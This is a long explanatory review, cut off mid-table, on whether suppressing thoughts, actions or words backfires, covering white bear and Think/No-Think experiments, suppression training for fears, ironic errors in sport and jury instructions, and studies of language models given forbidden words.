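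The most useful replication of the white bear experiment would include both people allowed to think freely and people told to concentrate, with and without mental load, and give everyone the same self-report and indirect measures. It should also follow people for longer. Most studies track the rebound only for as long as the suppression period lasted, so nobody knows whether it continues beyond about ten minutes.

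## When does suppression work?

The white bear experiments count how often a forbidden thought comes to mind. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green, of the University of Oregon, tested whether suppressing a memory makes it harder to recall later. They had people learn a set of word pairs, repeatedly refuse to recall some of the words, and then try to remember them all. People remembered the refused words slightly worse than words they had left alone. This looks like the opposite of a rebound, and some psychologists now argue that therapists have been too quick to warn patients against suppression.

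### The Think/No-Think task

Anderson and Green's Think/No-Think task has three stages. In the first experiment in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (Anderson and Green, 2001), 32 students began by learning 40 word pairs, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They practised until they could supply at least half of the second words when they saw the first.

In the second stage, the first word of a pair appeared on a screen as a reminder. For some pairs, the students had to recall the second word and say it aloud. For others, they had to look at the reminder for four seconds while keeping the second word out of consciousness. They had studied a list of these reminders beforehand, and a beep sounded if they answered one by mistake. The students had to answer on two-thirds of the trials, so answering became a habit that they had to override on the rest. Each pair appeared once, 8 times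 or 16 times, except for the baseline pairs, which never appeared.

In the third stage, the students had to recall the second word of every pair, whatever the earlier instructions had been. The more often they had blocked a word, the less likely they were to remember it. After 16 attempts, about a minute of blocking in total, recall was reliably below baseline. Researchers call this suppression-induced forgetting.

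The baseline pairs are needed because recalling a word makes it easier to remember later, so practice alone could explain a gap between recalled and blocked words. *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition*, a later study using the same task, found that practice improved memory and blocking reduced it. People remembered about 92 per cent of the words they had practised recalling, 83 per cent of the baseline words and 75 per cent of the blocked ones.

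Anderson and Green concluded that blocking had made the memory of "roach" itself harder to retrieve, because recall of the blocked words was again below baseline when they tested the students with a new reminder, "insect r___". They needed the second test because blocking might cause forgetting in other ways. A student who sees "ordeal" and deliberately thinks of an exam may later think of the exam instead of the roach, or the link between the two words may weaken. Either of these should impair recall only with the original reminder.

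The exam example resembles negative cuing, except that the distraction later makes the word harder to recall instead of bringing it to mind.

Anderson and Green ran three more experiments to test other explanations. Students forgot just as much when they were paid for correct answers and encouraged to guess, so they probably weren't holding words back. Another group heard that, according to research, forbidden words should be easier to remember, just as trying to fall asleep keeps people awake. Most believed this, but the group still forgot the forbidden words, so a wish to confirm the experimenter's expectations doesn't explain the result. In the last experiment, 16 students recalled the words silently, and this caused no forgetting, so staying silent was not enough to cause it.

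### How reliable is the forgetting?

Other laboratories haven't always found the effect. In 2006 Bulevich, Roediger and two colleagues published *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, and Niczyporuk lists several more failures to find it in healthy people.

The largest meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), a preprint co-authored by Anderson, pools 500 effects from 120 studies. It found that blocking reduced later recall by about 6 per cent. If this means percentage points, people forgot three extra words out of 50. The average effect size was between about 0.2 and 0.4, but results varied a lot between studies. People forgot more when they blocked personal memories and worries than when they blocked words or images. When they were tested with the original reminder, they also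 forgot more if they had blocked a word more often.

An effect of this size isn't much larger than the average rebound of 0.19 in the 2020 meta-analysis of white bear studies, although the two kinds of study calculate effect sizes differently. The results aren't much more consistent either. In *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found an average forgetting effect of 0.28 in healthy people, and estimated that the effect in a new sample could be anywhere from –0.38 to 0.95. The better reason to trust the forgetting effect is that it shows less sign of publication bias. Niczyporuk reports that most of the tests in the 2025 meta-analysis found no sign of it, whereas the rebound disappeared after correction for small-study bias. But Stramaccia and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated their figure for healthy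 people.

They also found that the effect was missing in depressed and anxious people, who might want it most. Depressed participants showed no reliable forgetting (0.05). Anxious participants, some of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), remembered the blocked items slightly better than the baseline ones (–0.21). The anxious group included only 90 people, from five studies, and none of these results show whether poor suppression leads to anxiety or anxiety makes suppression harder.

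### Training people to suppress their fears

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) tested whether people could learn to suppress their fears, and whether doing so would help or harm them. The researchers worked by video call with 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most came from a research unit's volunteer panels in Cambridge, 93 were women, and the average age was 27.

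Each participant listed 20 fears, 20 hopes and 36 neutral events that could happen to them within two years. Each fear had to be a specific event they had worried about at least three times in the past six months. For each event, participants chose a cue word as a reminder and a key detail that Mamat and Anderson later used to test their memory.

Mamat and Anderson randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. Each person suppressed eight events, and another eight of the same kind served as a baseline. When a cue word appeared in red, participants had to recognise the event, then block any further thought or image of it for four seconds by keeping their mind blank rather than thinking of something else. When a cue appeared in green, they had to vividly imagine a different event. Half of each group imagined hopes, and the rest imagined neutral events.

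Over three days they suppressed each event 36 times, for a total of less than two and a half minutes per event and about 19 minutes across all events.

Immediately after training, people recalled fewer key details of suppressed events than of baseline events (p = .005). The vividness of the events and the emotion people felt about them also fell more for suppressed events (p = .01 and p = .044, respectively). Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid than before training, and five found their baseline fears more vivid. Fifteen felt more anxious about the suppressed fears, and the same number felt more anxious about the baseline fears. Suppression therefore didn't seem to make fears worse, even for a minority.

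The participants also completed six measures of mental health. Those who had suppressed fears reported less depression, worry and negative emotion, and greater well-being, than before training. The group that had suppressed neutral events improved about as much in worry and negative emotion, but not in depression or well-being. On a score combining all six measures, the fear group improved more (p = .045). Imagining hopes gave no reliable advantage over imagining neutral events.

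Three months later, Mamat and Anderson tested everyone again.

| Measure | Immediately after training | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of key details | Lower for suppressed than baseline events | No difference |
| Vividness | Fell more for suppressed than baseline events | No difference |
| Emotion about the event | Fell more for suppressed than baseline events | No difference |
| Combined mental health score | Improved more in the fear group than the neutral group | No difference |
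| Depression in the fear group | Lower than before training | Still lower than before training |

The suppressed fears were no longer less accessible than the baseline fears, but they hadn't rebounded. On average, the suppressed events were still less vivid and less emotional than before training. Among the people who had suppressed fears, 14 now found those fears more vivid than before training, while 21 found the baseline fears more vivid.

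The baseline comparison is the better test for a rebound, since worries may fade over three months whatever people do. But participants may also have suppressed their baseline fears after the training, which could have hidden either a lasting benefit or a rebound. At the follow-up, 82 per cent of all participants said they had since used suppression on the events from the training, and 80 per cent said they had used it on new fears.

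People with the most symptoms seemed to gain the most. In the fear group, higher anxiety before training went with a larger improvement in mental health, both immediately (a correlation of .52) and after three months (.49). The same correlations were weak and not significant in the neutral group, which suggests that the pattern was not only due to extreme scores drifting back towards the average. Eleven people in the fear group scored high enough on a questionnaire to suggest PTSD. Three months later they were less depressed and less anxious than before training, whereas 18 similar people in the neutral group had not reliably improved.

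### Was it the suppression that helped?

Suppressing neutral events controls for practice at suppression and contact with an experimenter. Mamat and Anderson argue that it also controls for placebo effects, but people who spend three days working on their own fears have more reason to expect relief than people who spend three days on routine events.

The fear group also saw reminders of each suppressed fear 36 times during training, while the neutral group saw no reminders of fears. Repeatedly facing a reminder while nothing bad happens may reduce fear by itself, much as in exposure therapy, where patients deliberately confront what they fear. Mamat and Anderson suggest that their training partly uses the brain circuits through which fear fades. To find out whether suppression adds anything, researchers would need a third group who saw the same reminders and let the thoughts come.

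People may also have benefited from discovering that they could control their thoughts. Nearly three-quarters were surprised by how well they could do it. Mamat and Anderson suggest that training may have corrected a false belief that suppression is dangerous. If so, a short demonstration might work as well as three days of practice.

The evidence for a lasting benefit is also weaker than the result for depression suggests. Depression fell reliably in the fear group and not in the neutral group, but that doesn't show that the groups differed. Mamat and Anderson found a faster decline in the fear group when they modelled depression over all three tests, but the same kind of model failed for the other five measures. The groups did not differ on the combined score after three months. The PTSD finding depends on 11 people and on a questionnaire rather than a diagnosis.

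Mamat and Anderson also found that people who used suppression more during the three months improved more. This can't show that suppression caused the improvement, since people are more likely to keep using a technique that works for them.

The published results don't include a count of how often each fear came to mind, which is their most important gap for the dispute over rebound. Mamat and Anderson suggest that the suppressed fears may still have been less intrusive after three months, even though people could recall them on request, but they didn't measure this.

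### Why the two kinds of experiment seem to disagree

Suppression training can make something harder to recall on cue without making people think about it less often. After training, someone who dreads a job interview may find it harder to picture the panel when they see the word "interview", but still think about the interview every morning on the bus. Suppression would appear successful on a memory test, but not in a white bear experiment, where participants ring a bell each time they have the unwanted thought.

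The two tasks also differ in what people have to remember. Someone looking at "ordeal" can follow the instruction without keeping "roach" in mind, because the screen shows them when to start blocking and when to stop. Someone told not to think of a white bear has to remember an instruction that mentions the bear. Anderson and Huddleston consider this the white bear task's greatest problem. Niczyporuk replies that people with intrusive thoughts often know exactly what they want to avoid, so the white bear task is realistic in this respect. Mamat and Anderson's participants also had to recognise each fear before blocking it, so their training is a little more like the white bear task than the task with "ordeal" and "roach" is.

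People may also suppress thoughts in different ways. In the white bear task they choose their own method, and many look for distractions. Mamat and colleagues object that the instruction mixes several strategies, and that asking people to ring a bell "every time" the bear comes to mind suggests that they will fail. In Mamat and Anderson's training, people had to stop the memory from coming to mind without replacing it with another thought. Negative cuing requires distractions that later remind people of the fear, and people who managed to follow this instruction had none. Niczyporuk describes brain-imaging evidence that people can stop retrieval this way. When they do, control regions at the front of the brain become active, and activity falls below baseline in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories.

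Distraction doesn't always undermine forgetting. Stramaccia and colleagues found that healthy people forgot more when told either to block retrieval or to use a substitute thought than when given no specific method. This fits the red Volkswagen experiment, in which a single substitute reduced the rebound. The problem may be that people given a vague instruction go through one distraction after another.

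Finally, the white bear task usually involves one attempt lasting several minutes, while the Think/No-Think task involves many attempts lasting a few seconds each. Repetition increases forgetting, and the blocked item comes to mind less often as people practise. Van Schie and Anderson reported in 2018 that more unwanted memories came to mind when the reminder stayed on the screen longer. Perhaps people can block a thought for a few seconds but not for several minutes.

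These differences could all contribute, and the experiments don't show which matters most. Researchers could have people suppress the same fear with either kind of instruction, then test their memory of it and ask them several times a day whether it had come to mind.

Both lines of research agree that people can usually keep a thought away to some extent while they are trying, but less well when they have little attention to spare. Niczyporuk cites Think/No-Think studies in which mental load, fatigue or lack of sleep made suppression less effective.

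### Should patients suppress their thoughts?

Many clinical psychologists believe that suppression prolongs obsessions and traumatic memories, and their reasons go beyond the white bear experiments. Someone who keeps pushing away the memory of a car crash can't find out whether the danger they fear is still real. Their fear has no chance to fade through familiarity, and they may never come to feel that the crash is in the past. Exposure therapy addresses these problems by having people confront the memory. It works for many patients, and clinical guidelines recommend it as a first-choice treatment for PTSD and OCD.

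The success of exposure therapy doesn't prove that suppression made these patients ill. They may have suppressed their thoughts because they already had so many of them, and suppression may have been useless rather than harmful.

Questionnaire studies have the same problem. People who score higher on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, which Wegner and Zanakos designed to measure how much people tend to suppress thoughts, report more symptoms of depression, anxiety, PTSD and OCD. But some of its questions ask whether people have intrusive thoughts, not whether they try to suppress them. Niczyporuk reports that when researchers score the two kinds of question separately, symptoms usually correlate with intrusions and not with suppression. One exception is Rassin's finding that the suppression questions predicted depressive symptoms in people without a diagnosis.

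In 2024 Mamat and colleagues argued that clinicians should consider suppression as an additional tool, including for veterans and others with PTSD, OCD or phobias. They partly blame its bad reputation on the "memory wars" of the 1990s, when some therapists claimed to recover repressed memories of abuse and critics said their methods created false ones. They accept that suppression won't help everyone and call for replications in clinical groups. Most of their evidence that patients can learn to suppress thoughts comes from the 2023 training study, which Mamat also led.

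In 2025 Niczyporuk argued more cautiously that suppression may help healthy people with thoughts that serve no purpose, such as the memory of a social blunder they have already learned from. She thinks people with PTSD or OCD who keep having intrusive thoughts despite suppressing them may do better to avoid suppression, and that exposure-based therapy should remain their standard treatment.

She also argues that timing matters. Psychologists used to encourage people to talk through a traumatic event soon after it happened, but studies found that this "debriefing" was ineffective or even harmful. In some more recent trials, people who played a visual game such as Tetris soon after a trauma had over 60 per cent fewer intrusive memories, though a replication across several laboratories did not always support the long-term benefit. These findings suggest that confronting a memory immediately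 isn't always helpful. But the game trials are weak evidence for suppression, because the game is meant to interfere with how the memory is stored, and players don't have to try to keep it out of mind.

For people who already have persistent intrusive thoughts, exposure therapy has much better evidence behind it than suppression training. But many patients find exposure so distressing that they drop out, and others improve without losing all their symptoms. A trial could randomly assign these patients to suppression training or further exposure, then count their intrusive thoughts for several months. Niczyporuk points out that ethical approval for such studies is hard to get while suppression is presumed harmful, even though the studies would test that presumption.

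## What happens when people are told not to do, notice or use something?

Most instructions to avoid something are about behaviour rather than thoughts. Coaches tell players not to hit the net, and judges tell jurors not to use evidence they have already heard. A player can think about the net and still clear it, just as a child can think about a stove without touching it.

Telling people not to do something can have three outcomes. Suppose 10 in 100 waiters spill the soup when nobody has mentioned spilling. If only 5 spill it after the manager tells them not to, the instruction works. If 10 still spill it, the instruction doesn't help. The effect is ironic only if more than 10 spill it.

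### Putts and pendulums

Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff (1998), in *The Putt and the Pendulum*, tested whether ironic effects extend to movement. In the first experiment, novices putted a golf ball towards a glowing spot and were told not to hit it past the spot. Those who were also remembering a six-digit number overshot more than those who weren't. Both groups heard the same prohibition, so this comparison shows an effect of mental load. It doesn't show whether the prohibition increased overshooting, because remembering a number might lengthen putts even without it.

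The pendulum experiment came closer to testing the prohibition. People held a weight on a string and tried either to keep it steady or to keep it from swinging in one particular direction. According to The New Republic's *Scholarly Research on Effort Shows Trying Too Hard Can Be Bad*, those told not to let it swing in that direction were worse at preventing that swing than those who only had to hold it steady. The forbidden swing became more likely when people also counted backwards from 1,000 in threes or held a brick in their outstretched other hand.

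This is an ironic effect by the waiter test, but it could come from naming the direction rather than forbidding it. The people holding the pendulum steady hadn't heard any direction mentioned. People in a mention control group could have been told that pendulums often swing that way, without being told to prevent it.

Ironic errors were also more evident when people could watch what they were doing. Wegner and colleagues took this as a sign of the monitoring process, since watching gives it more to detect. But people who see a small swing may also make it larger by trying to correct it.

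Afremow (2001), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad*, lists three later studies that did not fully replicate these results. In his own experiment, 96 billiards students shot at a target in three blocks of 15 attempts. Before the second block, he told some to try not to choke, meaning not to play worse under pressure, and told others to try to relax. A control group, given neither instruction, became more accurate in the second block, while the other two groups' accuracy stayed the same. Counting backwards did not change the effect of the instructions.

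Afremow counts this as support for Wegner's theory. The instructions may well have hindered the students, but "try to relax" hindered them as much as "try not to choke", so naming the failure can't be the whole reason. Any extra instruction may distract someone who is still learning a shot.

### Does pressure cause the error, or does the prohibition?

Since then, most tests involving movement have come from sport. *A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023) covers 24 studies from 17 articles, with tasks such as penalty kicks, darts and tennis serves. It classes 22 as consistent with Wegner's theory and two as inconclusive.

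The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One of the 22 studies found that people told to rehearse the words "don't shake" became less steady under low load but not under high load, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The review did not pool effect sizes because the studies differed too much. It also included only peer-reviewed publications, which leaves out null results like Afremow's. None of the studies took place during real competition.

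Most of the studies also have the same weakness as the golf experiment. Everyone receives the same prohibition, and the comparison is between high and low pressure. If the forbidden error becomes more common under high pressure, the cause may be that pressure makes people play worse in every way.

In *Don't miss, don't miss, d'oh!*, Woodman, Barlow and Gorgulu (2015) dealt with part of this problem by counting two kinds of miss. They had 40 male university hockey players shoot at a 45-centimetre-wide strip just inside the right-hand post. Players scored one point for a hit, nothing for a miss to the left, and lost a point for a miss to the right, which they were told to be particularly careful to avoid. Each player took 30 shots under these rules and another 30 with a £100 prize for the highest scorer.

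With the prize at stake, players hit the target less often and missed to the right more often, but they missed to the left no more than before. General clumsiness would have increased both kinds of miss. However, the forbidden side was always the right, and Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that anxious players may tend to slice the ball that way. Every player heard the warning in both conditions, so the experiment can't show how they would have shot without it. In a second study, with darts, anxious people again hit the forbidden zone more often, and their darts landed more precisely within it.

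By contrast, a study of highly trained volleyball players found no ironic effect. Under pressure they did not serve more balls into the forbidden zone, although their other errors changed.

### Missing on the other side

Golfers told not to leave a putt short often hit it too far. De la Peña, Murray and Janelle reported this in *Implicit overcompensation* (2008), which tested 48 people under four kinds of load, including distracting sounds and an incentive to do well. People left the ball short when told not to putt too far. Their explanation is that "don't leave it short" implies that too long is better than too short. This explanation doesn't require a monitoring process, and it predicts the same error with or without load.

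*The Effects of Avoidant Instructions on Golf Putting Proficiency and Kinematics* tested the idea with 28 golfers, half of them skilled and half less skilled, on a sloping green. After ten ordinary putts, each golfer took 20 more with a warning not to miss on one side of the hole. They missed about twice as often on the opposite side as on the forbidden side (5.48 misses against 2.76). The experimenters chose the forbidden side at random, so the misses should have split about evenly if the warning had no effect.

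The prohibition worked in the narrow sense that both groups missed mostly on the permitted side, but it lowered the less skilled golfers' scores from 38.2 to 35.0 out of 50. Their swings also became slower, perhaps because they had begun to control them consciously. The skilled golfers' scores hardly changed (42.4 before and 43.0 after). Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on what lies on each side. If there is a lake on the right and grass on the left, a golfer may happily accept more misses to the left.

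Timing may explain some of the disagreement between the golf studies. Beilock, Afremow and two colleagues told novice golfers not to imagine leaving the ball short. Afremow recounts that these golfers tended to leave the first putt after the instruction short, but tended to hit the ball too far across all their putts. Wegner's golf experiment measured a single putt. Perhaps golfers first make the error named in the instruction and then overcorrect. If so, averaging many putts could hide an ironic effect, and measuring only the first could exaggerate how much it matters.

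### Ignoring what is in front of you

Studies of attention show a similar change over time. In 2006 Yehoshua Tsal and Tal Makovski had people respond to a target while ignoring distractors whose positions they knew in advance. Occasionally two dots appeared at the same instant instead, one where people expected a distractor and one where they expected nothing. People tended to see the dot in the distractor's place as appearing first. Things we attend to seem to appear earlier, so people had apparently attended to the place they meant to ignore.

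Jeff Moher and Howard Egeth reported in 2012 that telling people which colour to ignore slowed their search for a target. They flashed dots on the display at different moments and found that attention went first to items in that colour and then away from them, so people apparently had to find those items before they could reject them. In a later study by Corbin Cunningham and Egeth, people ignored the same colour over many trials. At first they were slower than when they had no information about colour, but after long practice they were faster.

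The same instruction therefore backfired early and worked later. The comparison trials named no colour, so the early delay doesn't show that forbidding a colour is worse than just mentioning it. Part of the delay may also come from having to apply the cue.

People can't avoid a sound by looking away. In *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to*, Kolbeinsson, Asutay and colleagues (2022) asked people to shut out a sound while memorising sequences of letters. A control group did the same task with no instruction about the sound. The first experiment tested 60 people with a steady, neutral noise, and both groups remembered about the same amount (55 and 57 per cent correct). But steady noise rarely disrupts this kind of memory, so there was little disruption for suppression to reduce.

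Afterwards, everyone searched for a symbol on a screen while the same noise played. Those who had tried to shut it out responded about 51 milliseconds faster. In a further listening task they were about 10 milliseconds faster, whether they heard the old noise or a new one. This suggests they were more alert in general rather than especially sensitive to the noise they had suppressed.

The second experiment had 80 people and used unpleasant tones resembling tinnitus. This time the suppressors were no faster at searching, but they made relatively more errors after the suppressed tone (odds ratio 2.50, interval about 1.2 to 5.2). Kolbeinsson and colleagues treat both the faster responses and the extra errors as signs of a rebound. The errors are better evidence because they were specific to the suppressed tone and made performance worse.

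Kolbeinsson and colleagues also report that the suppressors in the second experiment found the tone louder, but the average ratings, on a scale up to 100, don't support this.

| Sound | Suppressors | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, noise from the memory task | 49.8 | 65.7 |
| Experiment 1, comparison noise | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Experiment 2, tone from the memory task | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Experiment 2, comparison tone | 51.2 | 62.3 |

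In the second experiment, the suppressors and the controls rated the loudness of the tone from the memory task almost the same. The suppressors found it louder only relative to the comparison tone, which they rated as quieter than the controls did. In the first experiment, the suppressors rated the noise they had suppressed as quieter than the controls did, but the difference was not reliable. The two experiments are therefore weak evidence that trying not to hear a sound makes it seem louder.

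### Stereotypes, secrets and inadmissible evidence

Neil Macrae and colleagues, whose 1994 paper also proposed the repeated-priming explanation of the rebound, tested whether stereotypes return after people suppress them. People in Britain saw a photograph of a skinhead and wrote about a typical day in his life. Half were told to avoid stereotypes, and their passages were less stereotypical than the others'. But when they wrote about another skinhead without that instruction, their passages were more stereotypical than the other group's. In a second experiment, as Wegner describes, people who had suppressed stereotypes chose to sit further away from a skinhead in a waiting room.

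The instruction worked while it applied and had an ironic effect afterwards. The seating result makes it harder to argue that people were only writing what they thought the experimenter wanted. But nobody had mentioned stereotypes to the control group, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of being reminded that skinheads have a reputation.

Wegner also describes a study in which speakers had to describe a triangle to a listener. Both people could see that triangle, but only the speaker could see a second, larger one. The word "triangle" was enough for the listener, and "small triangle" gave away that there was a bigger one. Speakers were more likely to add "small" when they were told to conceal the larger triangle. This is an ironic effect that occurs during the attempt itself, and in ordinary speech rather than in reports of thoughts. However, the instruction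 to conceal the larger triangle also drew attention to it.

Jurors face a different problem, because they must set aside something they already know. Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants in a 2006 meta-analysis. In a typical study, mock jurors read or watched a trial in which the judge told them to disregard a piece of evidence. The evidence still influenced their verdicts.

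This result, which people often cite as a case of instructions backfiring, would show an ironic effect only if the evidence influenced these jurors more than jurors who heard it and received no instruction. A difference from jurors who never heard the evidence shows only that the instruction failed to remove its influence. Steblay and colleagues also found that contested evidence had a strong influence when the judge ruled it admissible. An objection followed by "you may use this" also draws attention to the evidence, so attention alone can explain some of its influence.

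Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence. Wegner's model doesn't obviously predict this, since jurors have just as much to monitor for when they are given a reason. A simpler explanation is that jurors want to reach the right verdict. A juror who has heard a confession may still believe it after being told to disregard it, but can discount it on learning that it was unreliable.

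### Does the usual advice help?

The most common advice is to say what to do instead of what to avoid. The 2023 review describes a test in which highly trained dancers balanced on a wobble board while counting backwards. They moved more when told "don't wobble" than when told "hold steady". Both groups had the same load, so this comparison tests the effect of the wording, unlike most of the sport studies. The pendulum experiment, which used a similar instruction to hold steady, also supports the advice.

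Wording an instruction positively may not be enough to prevent ironic errors. In a simulated penalty task, footballers prone to these errors kicked closer to the goalkeeper when told either to pass the keeper or not to aim at the keeper than when given a neutral instruction. Both of the instructions that led to closer kicks mentioned the keeper, but only the one not to aim at the keeper made these players look at the keeper for longer. The researchers had picked out the players who made ironic errors, so the result may not apply to footballers in general. But it suggests that a coach should name the open corner and not mention the keeper. Likewise, a manager could tell a waiter to keep the tray level.

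The red Volkswagen experiment supports the advice to use one substitute, since doing so reduced the rebound. In sport, the evidence is mixed. The golf paper on avoidant instructions cites a study in which a cue word related to the task prevented ironic effects. But in Beilock and colleagues' experiment, replacing the image of a bad putt with a good one did not protect performance, while golfers who imagined only good putts improved. Those in the replacement group still had to notice the bad image before replacing it. A substitute may help more if people start with it instead of waiting for the unwanted image to appear.

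Reducing mental load is the advice with the most studies behind it. The hockey players and most of the athletes in the review made fewer forbidden errors when less was at stake, and the reversals of mood, relaxation and sleep also appeared under load. This advice is sensible even if Wegner's theory is wrong, because people do most things better without distraction. But it is hard to follow in an important match, and it may do little to prevent overcompensation, which appeared in golfers who had no second task.

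Practice helped people ignore a colour, and the skilled golfers kept their scores when the less skilled ones didn't. The colour experiment is the stronger evidence that practice helps, because it followed the same people as they practised, while skilled golfers differ from weaker ones in more than practice. Skill doesn't make people immune, though. The hockey players were experienced, and one study in the 2023 review found ironic errors in elite athletes.

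Acceptance has less support as a way of avoiding actions than as a way of coping with thoughts. In Wallaert and colleagues' experiment, giving people permission to think of the white bear reduced the effect of load on lapses. Afremow tested whether billiards players would do better if they stopped trying to control themselves, and they did not. But load had produced no ironic errors in his experiment, so it was a weak test of whether letting go prevents them. In 2009 Wegner thought that relaxing the effort to control oneself looked promising, but that it was too early to recommend particular treatments.

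Prohibitions are still useful in some cases. A visitor who doesn't know that a wire is live needs to hear "don't touch that wire", even if the words draw their attention to it, because they wouldn't learn of the danger from an instruction such as "walk on the left". A plain prohibition is also better than none when one mistake is much worse than its opposite, as with the lake, or when its effect matters only while it is in force. People asked to avoid stereotypes, for example, did write less stereotypical passages at first. The speaker can add a good alternative to the prohibition if there is one, and the jury studies suggest adding a reason if people may doubt the rule.

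## What happens when a language model is told not to say something?

People who write prompts for language models use prohibitions too. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that programmers had written into their software, found at least one negative instruction in about 31 per cent of them. Most of these instructions restrict the output, and many seem to target known tendencies of language models, such as wordiness or invented facts.

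Telling a language model not to say a word can work, make no difference or backfire, as with the waiters told not to spill the soup. The effect is easier to measure in models than in people, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the prohibition and compare the probabilities of the forbidden word.

### A prohibition followed by distracting text

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that anyone can download and run, ranging from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of the 5,000 prompts gave a topic and a forbidden word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt is a request for a text about farm animals that doesn't mention sheep, followed by a statement that people often raise cows and pigs for food.

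This example uses a semantic distractor, meaning text about the same topic. Other prompts used syntactic distractors, which were grammatical sentences with little content, or repeated what the prompt had already said. After the distracting text, Mann and colleagues looked up the probability that the forbidden word would come next. They compared it with the average after the longest distracting texts:

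Δ*s*(ℓ) = log₂ *p*(forbidden word | ℓ) – μ

Here ℓ is the amount of distracting text, ranked from 0 for the least to 1 for the most, and μ is the average of log₂ *p* when ℓ is at least 0.95. Δ*s* is measured in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sheep" has a probability of 0.001 after the longest texts and 0.004 right after the prohibition. The probability has doubled twice, so Δ*s* is 2 bits. The model would still write "sheep" as the next word only four times in a thousand, so Δ*s* can be large even when the model almost always follows the instruction.

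In eight of the nine models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after the longest texts. The effect was strongest with semantic distractors and weakest with repetition. In the ninth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was minimal or negative. Mann and colleagues suspect this is because of its architecture or because it was trained on a larger share of synthetic data.

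Mann and colleagues conclude that a model becomes more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it, an effect they call "ironic rebound." In research on people, this would be called immediate enhancement, because they measure the word's probability while the prohibition still applies.

### Is it the prohibition or the word?

A simpler explanation is that language models are more likely to produce a word that has just appeared in the text, and that this effect fades as more text follows. The baseline in the formula can't rule this out, because it comes from prompts that contain the same prohibition further back. The fading effect would make Δ*s* positive whether the prompt had forbidden the word, recommended it or mentioned it in passing.

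Mann and colleagues define a second measure, which compares each prompt with a neutral one of the same length. But the neutral prompt leaves out the instruction, including the forbidden word. The invented figures below show why the comparison also needs a control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

| Start of the prompt (invented data) | Probability of "sheep" right after | Probability after 1,024 tokens |
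|---|---|---|
| "Do not mention sheep" | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| "You may mention sheep" | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| No mention of sheep | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Both of Mann and colleagues' measures would give a rebound of 2 bits here. One compares the prohibition with the same prohibition at a distance, and the other compares it with the prompt that doesn't mention sheep. Yet the prohibition has worked, because "sheep" is less than half as probable after it as after a prompt that names the word without forbidding it.

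*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the prompt mentions the target word without forbidding it. The word appeared in 48.3 per cent of outputs in that control and in none when the prompt forbade it.

The results also fit fading influence better than Wegner's prediction that load makes suppression backfire. Mann and colleagues treat the distracting text as a mental load and write in their abstract that the effect intensifies with longer distractors, but their figures show it fading. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the load scale, which is only a few tokens if every length was equally common in the dataset.

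The topic of the semantic distractors could explain why they had the strongest effect, though fading influence may not. A sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next word even if nobody has mentioned sheep. The baseline formula doesn't distinguish between types of distractor, so it wouldn't remove this difference.

Another reason for caution is that five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-2.7B, Bloom-560M and Pythia-410M) were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so we shouldn't expect them to obey a prohibition. These five include the two models with the largest average effect, Bloom-560M and GPT-NeoX-20B.

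### Which attention heads matter?

Mann and colleagues then examined the internals of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions. They switched off its more than 1,000 attention heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. If switching off a head makes the word less likely, that head normally promotes it.

Most attention heads made almost no difference, and 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the total effect. Heads in the first eight of the model's 32 layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, while the heads that promoted it most strongly were in the middle, around layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues describe this as a struggle in which the model first suppresses the word and then partly undoes that suppression.

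The measurements are useful, but they don't establish this interpretation. Some heads might copy earlier words and others might prevent repetition whether or not the text contains a prohibition. To find heads that respond to the prohibition itself, an experimenter would have to switch off the same heads while the model processes "you may mention sheep" and look for those whose effect differs from their effect under the prohibition. Mann and colleagues hope that adjusting a few heads could make models better at following instructions, but adjusting heads chosen without this comparison might only make models worse at repeating words they need.

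### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

Mann and colleagues forbade a word that was one of many the model could have used. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, forbade the most natural answer. In a typical prompt, the model was told to complete "Don't count your chickens before they ___" with one word, but not to use "hatch". Rana gave 2,500 such prompts to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and collected 16 answers to each. The prompts included idioms, facts, common-sense questions and some deliberately strange sentences.

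Rana calls the pull towards the forbidden word semantic pressure. It is the probability that the model would answer with that word if nothing forbade it, added up over different spellings:

*P*₀ = Σ *P*(spelling | question without the prohibition)

As a made-up example, if the probability is 0.70 for "Paris", 0.05 for "paris" and 0.01 for "PARIS", the pressure is their sum, 0.76. When the model splits a spelling into several tokens, the spelling's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

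The higher the pressure, the more often the model used the forbidden word. Rana fitted a logistic curve to this relation:

*P*(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^–(*b*₀ + *b*₁*P*₀))

The slope *b*₁ was 2.76, so each 0.1 increase in pressure multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.3. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
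|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
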